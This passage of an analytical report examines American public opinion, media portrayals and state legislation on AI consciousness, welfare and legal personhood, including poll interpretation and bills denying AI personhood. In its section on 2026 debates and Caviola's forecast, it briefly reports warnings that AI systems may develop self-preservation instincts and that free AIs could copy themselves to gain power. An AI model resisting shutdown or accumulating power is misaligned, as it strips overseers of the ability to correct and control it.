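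The objection is fair if anyone uses that result to show what the public thinks. A test that measures votes identifies which claims help a candidate, and a false claim can help as much as a true one. But respondents weren't uniformly hostile to AI in the rest of the survey. Although 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. ITIF itself accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

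### Sophia's citizenship

Arguments over who benefits from treating AI as a person predate ChatGPT. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Sophia thanked the kingdom from the stage, but nobody explained what the citizenship entitled the robot to.

The announcement brought worldwide coverage to a conference meant to attract investors and to a company that earned money from the robot's appearances. Critics pointed out that Sophia had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, when Saudi women still needed a guardian's permission for many things. Migrant workers could live in the country for decades without becoming citizens. These critics saw the robot's citizenship as an insult to people who lacked the same rights.

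No survey tracked views on robot citizenship before and after the stunt, so there is no good way to tell whether it changed opinion. It clearly didn't persuade Americans, since those Lima and colleagues surveyed about three years later opposed nationality for robots on average. Giving a machine what some people are denied might even reduce support for milder protections. An experiment could test this by describing the Sophia case to half the participants before asking all of them about AI rights.

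### Who gains from talk of AI consciousness

Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, make a similar charge against today's AI companies. They argue that the debate about consciousness is really about legal protection. In their view, once people accept that an AI can suffer, overriding its wishes looks like coercion and switching it off looks like killing. They say companies could then create protected beings whenever they liked and blame those beings for harm. They cite Anthropic's ban on abusing its models and Elon Musk's support for it, and contrast Musk's concern for software with his treatment of people.

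Anthropic cites uncertainty as the reason for its work on model welfare (the possible interests of AI systems themselves). When it announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025, it said there was no scientific consensus on whether AI could be conscious. That August it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, which it described as an easy precaution in case their welfare matters. Researchers outside the companies also argue for precautions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), whose contributors included members of New York University and Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant agency by about 2035. It concludes that companies have a responsibility to prepare. One contributor later joined Anthropic, which may mean that the company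 hired someone who shared its concern or that independent and company research are not clearly separate.

It is not obvious whether a company gains financially by presenting its AI as possibly sentient. It could profit from the kind of attachment that warm chatbots created in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. But 69% of Americans support a ban on sentient AI, so telling them its product might be sentient is risky. Companies also disagree with one another. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that developers should avoid building AI that seems conscious, partly because people would start campaigning for its rights. That position suits a company that sells office software. Concern for Claude's welfare may likewise suit a company that wants to be seen as ethical.

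Even a proven commercial motive wouldn't show that AI can't suffer. Naaman and Pasquale accept that others may accuse them of motivated reasoning too, because they reject AI consciousness partly because of what would follow from it. They reply that no test can ever settle whether AI is conscious, so society should decide according to its values, and should choose not to treat AI as conscious in order to protect human rights. People who think evidence can make AI suffering more or less likely will see this rule as risking another being's interests, while those who think it can't will see research on model welfare as a distraction.

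Naaman and Pasquale's argument works better against some AI rights than others. Free speech for AI could let companies flood public debate with machine-written text, and legal personhood could let them shift liability to a machine. Protecting AI from cruelty need not do either. The law already forbids cruelty to dogs and still holds owners responsible when their dogs bite. Naaman and Pasquale's remaining objection to protecting AI from cruelty is that they expect enforcing rules about AI's feelings to take resources from people.

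Not all opponents of AI rights deny that AI could deserve them. According to *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, the institute has endorsed a principle that AI systems must not have legal personhood and should not "be designed such that they deserve personhood". A companion principle forbids using AI as a shield against liability. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and its position on personhood gives it a reason to want a ban on sentient AI apart from any concern for the AI. Some of the survey support for such a ban may come from people who share that reason.

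Researchers have not shown whether the dispute over motives affects the public. They could test this by giving two randomly assigned groups the same argument for protecting AI and telling one group that an AI company had paid for it. About three-quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so knowing who paid might remove most of the argument's effect. A third group could read the case against AI rights with a note about who had funded it.

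## What portrayals and opinion polls do in policy debates

Campaigners usually hope to change the law by changing public opinion first. But legislators read stories about AI too, so a portrayal can also reach them directly.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested whether stories about AI get as much attention from legislators as expert information does (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

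The researchers then recorded whether offices clicked on links to further material, registered for a webinar for legislators or attended it. Offices that received a story engaged 34% more than the control group, and those that received expert information engaged 28% more. Ethics and competition attracted equal interest. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give the effect of stories as 30%.

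These are relative increases. If 10% of the control group had engaged, 13.4% of the offices that received a story would have done so, and 12.8% of those that received expert information. With roughly 2,400 offices in each group, chance could easily produce the 0.6-point gap between them. The experiment therefore shows that stories get about as much attention as expert information, which is surprising in such a technical field.

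But opening a story doesn't show how a legislator will vote, since a legislator may open one about facial recognition in order to argue against it. Part of the effect may also come from the control email, since almost any news about AI is more interesting than a think tank's description of itself. The study's examples were about harm to people or rivalry with China, so they don't show how legislators would react to a story about a suffering machine.

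Bill sponsorship is public, so researchers could still check whether the offices that received stories later sponsored more AI bills than the others. One email probably made little difference, but that comparison would at least measure lawmaking.

### Whose views reach legislators

There is some evidence that public interest in AI comes before political interest. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tended to do the same soon afterwards. This was true for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethics.

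Schiff warns that such patterns are only limited evidence of causation. A product launch, for example, might get the public talking at once and Congress a little later. The result on ethics may have arisen because politicians did not need the public to raise the subject. About 5% of the public's messages concerned AI's social and ethical implications, compared with 28% of those from Congress.

*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to their constituents and national politicians, and especially to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If so, a film that creates a few thousand committed activists could affect a legislature more than one that shifts average opinion by two points.

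Legislators also say they want to hear from experts. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and asked them to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

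### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including companies and human beings. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 US states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood. By September 2026, four of those states had passed such laws.

| State | Status in 2026 | Effect on AI |
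|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's statutes, without an explicit ban |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals and nature |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" |
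| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March | Denies AI personhood |
| Ohio | Pending in June | Denies AI personhood and consciousness |
| Missouri | Several bills, pending in June | Two would declare AI "non-sentient" and bar it from marriage |
| Washington, South Carolina | Pending in June | Would deny personhood to a list of non-human things copied from Utah's law |
| Wisconsin | Introduced | Would deny AI marriage, all other rights and consciousness |
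| Kentucky | Planned in September | Would stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability |

The four laws differ in form. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) contains a flat prohibition, with an exception for companies, towns and other bodies that were already legal persons. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's legislators considered a similar prohibition but removed it and passed a general definition of "person" instead. Tennessee's law is also a definition, but it names AI. It passed by votes of 93–2 and 26–6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

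No AI system is a legal person in the United States, so these laws change little for now. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person later. Tony Rost notes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that they also have no expiry date. If the public came to favour AI rights, advocates would still have to get the laws repealed. Rost, who runs the group behind the Sentience Readiness Index, suggests requiring legislators to renew such laws after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

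A New Jersey bill would class chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, traces it to a model bill by three advocacy groups that treats chatbots as products, not people. Legislators introduced the New Jersey bill in October, and it was still in committee in mid-November.

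None of these measures does what most Americans tell pollsters they want, which is to ban sentient AI and to treat it with respect if it exists, and some could get in the way. Under the bill that the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* summarises, AI systems would count as non-sentient "for all purposes under state law", so a ban on building sentient AI or a law against mistreating it would have nothing to apply to.

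### What the sponsors cite

The first of these laws had little to do with AI. When Idaho representative Tammy Nichols introduced the bill in February 2022, she told a committee that some organisations wanted personhood for non-human entities to limit access to natural resources, according to the Associated Press article *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* (2022). In Washington State, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a similar bill three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river.

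Later sponsors have talked more about AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites a chatbot's candidacy in Wyoming, companies that appointed robots as chief executives, and the suicides of people who had become attached to AI companions. One sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". In Ohio, Representative Thaddeus Claggett invoked the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their software. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, the Democrat planning Kentucky's bill, has a similar aim.

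Portrayals of AI feature in these debates. In Idaho's hearings, Nichols warned of brothels staffed by robots, a tree that owned itself and an orangutan with legal rights. Liebman, a law professor who heads an animal-justice programme and opposes the laws, argues that the sponsors used apocryphal examples to create a moral panic. But legislators who already want a bill will look for vivid examples, so their use of these stories doesn't show that the stories caused the bills. In a later email to Kalantry, reported in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (2025), Nichols wrote that Idaho wanted to protect human dignity and accountability from AI. She sent it after ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger subject than it was when she proposed the law.

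The link to public opinion is even weaker. The sponsors' published reasons don't mention polls. The laws fit national opinion, since only 31% of Americans with a view support legal rights for sentient AI. But if legislators had mirrored their voters, about three in ten would have voted against the bills, and in the Oklahoma House only two members did. Legislators have also copied text from other states, so the bills in twelve states can't be counted as separate responses to public opinion. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri list the same 11 prohibited categories, including weather and astronomical objects.

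Researchers could test the link by checking whether opposition to AI rights was stronger in states before they passed these laws, but existing surveys are too small. A national sample of 1,232 people, like the Sentience Institute's in 2021, would include only about seven from Idaho.

### The public arguments of 2026

Opponents of AI personhood disagree about what AI is. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) summarises three pieces that *The Guardian* published on the subject in early 2026. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI, called consciousness a red herring that distracts from the real issues, and an editorial called personhood an "ill-advised debate". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warned in an interview that some systems may already be developing an instinct for self-preservation, and that legal rights might prevent people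 from switching them off.

Section 99 of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* states that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, have no moral conscience and don't understand the language they produce, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less certain at the encyclical's presentation in the Vatican. He said his team keeps finding internal states in its models that work like joy, fear and grief. The columnist Ross Douthat argued that resisting the growing belief in AI personhood would take philosophical and spiritual argument, not just brusque dismissal.

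Nobody appears to have measured the encyclical's effect on Catholics. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, the share of Americans who thought some AI was already sentient was 17% in 2024, before the encyclical appeared, and 17% in November 2026. That rules out a large national effect, but it can't show whether the Pope reassured Catholics who had begun to wonder if AI was sentient.

These portrayals may affect the public differently even though their authors all oppose personhood. FrameWorks found signs that telling people AI isn't conscious made them less inclined to see a mind in it and less afraid of it. The Pope's argument might do the same, which would weaken support for both rights and restrictions. Bengio's argument resembles the description of Corion as independent, which made readers more fearful of AI but also more willing to treat it morally. An argument against AI rights could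 therefore create some sympathy for AI. To test this, researchers would need to show each argument to a different group and ask both groups about rights and bans.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because AI works in swarms. They also warn that legal status could lead to a loss of control over AI. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which had already endorsed a principle against AI personhood.

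Some legal scholars defend limited personhood for AI without claiming that it feels anything. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal body that would make it possible to identify which AI agent caused a harm and hold it accountable. According to an article in AI Frontiers, a company can own property and pay fines without being conscious, and an AI agent with its own money might obey the law to avoid losing it. The risks listed in the article include one company creating huge numbers of digital "persons" with a right to vote.

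This argument resembles the most persuasive message in the experiment by Lima and colleagues, which mentioned that companies and a river already have rights. The argument doesn't depend on sentience, so polls about sentient AI are of little use for predicting how the public would receive it.

### Caviola's forecast of division

Caviola's 2024 essay *AI rights will divide us*, since revised, predicts a long disagreement over whether AIs are sentient and what rights they deserve. He thinks the disagreement could lead to national or even global conflict.

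On one side, he expects people with strong emotional bonds to AI. He thinks companies will sell AI companions that listen well, remember their users and seem human, because customers want them. Some may ask for more freedom. Their users will come to see them as beings who need protection, and people with broader ethical concerns about AI will agree.

He expects the other side to include people who feel little for digital beings and people with something to lose. Companies could make trillions of dollars from AI workers, but only if they own them. Customers may not want to pay more so that AI suffers less. Other people will fear that AIs with rights could accumulate power, since a free AI could copy itself and its copies could outvote humans.

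Caviola also expects people to treat different AIs very differently, much as they love their pets and ignore factory farms. They might insist on good treatment for companion AIs while neglecting systems that work in the background. The experiment on pairs of artificial beings supports this, because people gave more protection to beings that express emotions or have humanlike bodies.

The evidence for growing division is mixed. One simple measure of division is the chance that two randomly chosen people with an opinion on a statement disagree. If a share p of those with an opinion agrees with the statement, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is 0% when everyone holds the same opinion and 50% when opinion splits evenly. This measure gives the following results for the Sentience Institute's surveys.

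| Statement about sentient AI | Chance of disagreement, 2021 | Chance of disagreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It deserves respect | 38% | 46% |
| It should have legal rights | 47% | 43% |
| There should be a global ban on developing it | 49% | 43% |

Americans have become more divided over whether sentient AI deserves respect, but less divided over legal rights and bans. Opinion moved against AI on all three issues. The division over respect grew because fewer people thought sentient AI deserved it, not because a movement for AI rights was gaining support.

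The evidence only partly supports the idea that emotional bonds with AI increase support for AI rights. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment, warm chatbots created attachment and slightly raised belief in AI consciousness, but researchers don't seem to have followed attached users to see whether they come to support AI rights. In national surveys, support for those rights fell while chatbot use grew. This doesn't refute Caviola, because a small attached minority could form even as average support falls. In the Emma experiments, people's ratings of the more advanced versions already varied widely.

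People's attachment to chatbots has also provoked opposition to AI rights. Sponsors of a Tennessee bill cited it as a reason to deny AI personhood. If that reaction is common, others will propose more such laws as attachment to chatbots grows.

There is less evidence on how much people would give up to avoid hurting AI. Most people in Caviola's experiment gave up five cents each time to avoid hurting a chatbot that begged them to stop. Researchers could raise the price to one dollar and then five to see how quickly people's concern disappears. Fear of AI is easier to document, since 82% of Americans now think it may harm future generations. However, bill sponsors cite religion or companies' attempts to escape liability more often than this fear, and the essay doesn't list religion among the main motives.

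Politicians are not yet divided in the way the forecast predicts, as the votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma show. Jacobson and colleagues studied four earlier state laws on AI and found that the parties cooperated when legislators saw AI as raising a new problem, such as a lack of transparency. The parties split when the debate turned to racial discrimination, where each already had a position. AI personhood could become partisan if people linked it to abortion. Kalantry notes that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, also have laws that treat embryos as people. Existing party loyalties could then cause the division before many voters had bonded with an AI.

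Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that public deliberation can build a shared view of how to treat AI among people who still disagree about whether it is conscious. The five-cent game gives some reason for hope, because people who were almost certain that the chatbot couldn't suffer mostly spared it anyway.

### How true figures mislead

Both sides of this debate can find support in polls. In a 2026 survey, 64% of Americans with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 69% supported a ban on developing them. An advocate of AI rights can accurately cite the first figure and an opponent the second, but an audience that hears only one will get the wrong idea of public opinion.

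The two groups of supporters must also overlap, so the figures can't describe two opposing camps. If the same 100 people answered both questions, and 64 supported respect and 69 supported a ban, then at least 64 + 69 − 100 = 33 supported both. As many as 64 could have, since the two views are compatible. The exact minimum is uncertain because the percentages leave out people with no opinion, who may differ between questions, but anyone could count the overlap in the institute's published data.

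Both quotations are also misleading if they leave out the word "sentient". Most Americans don't think any existing AI is sentient, so their answers about respect concern a hypothetical machine. Someone can agree that such a machine deserves respect, or support banning it, without wanting ChatGPT to be treated better or shut down.

The word "rights" needs similar care. A politician defending a personhood ban could cite the finding that only 31% support legal rights for sentient AI, while a critic could cite the 51% who support welfare standards for it. The two results are compatible because welfare standards don't require legal personhood. Neither figure measures support for a personhood ban, since neither question was about one.

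Surveys of experts can mislead in the same way. Rost cites the 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade, and adds that this means a 70% to 75% chance that it won't. A campaigner could accurately say that researchers see a one-in-four chance of conscious AI, and an opponent that they think it unlikely. But it would be false to say that a quarter of researchers expect conscious AI. The figure is the middle researcher's estimate of a probability, so it could be 25% even if no researcher expected conscious AI.
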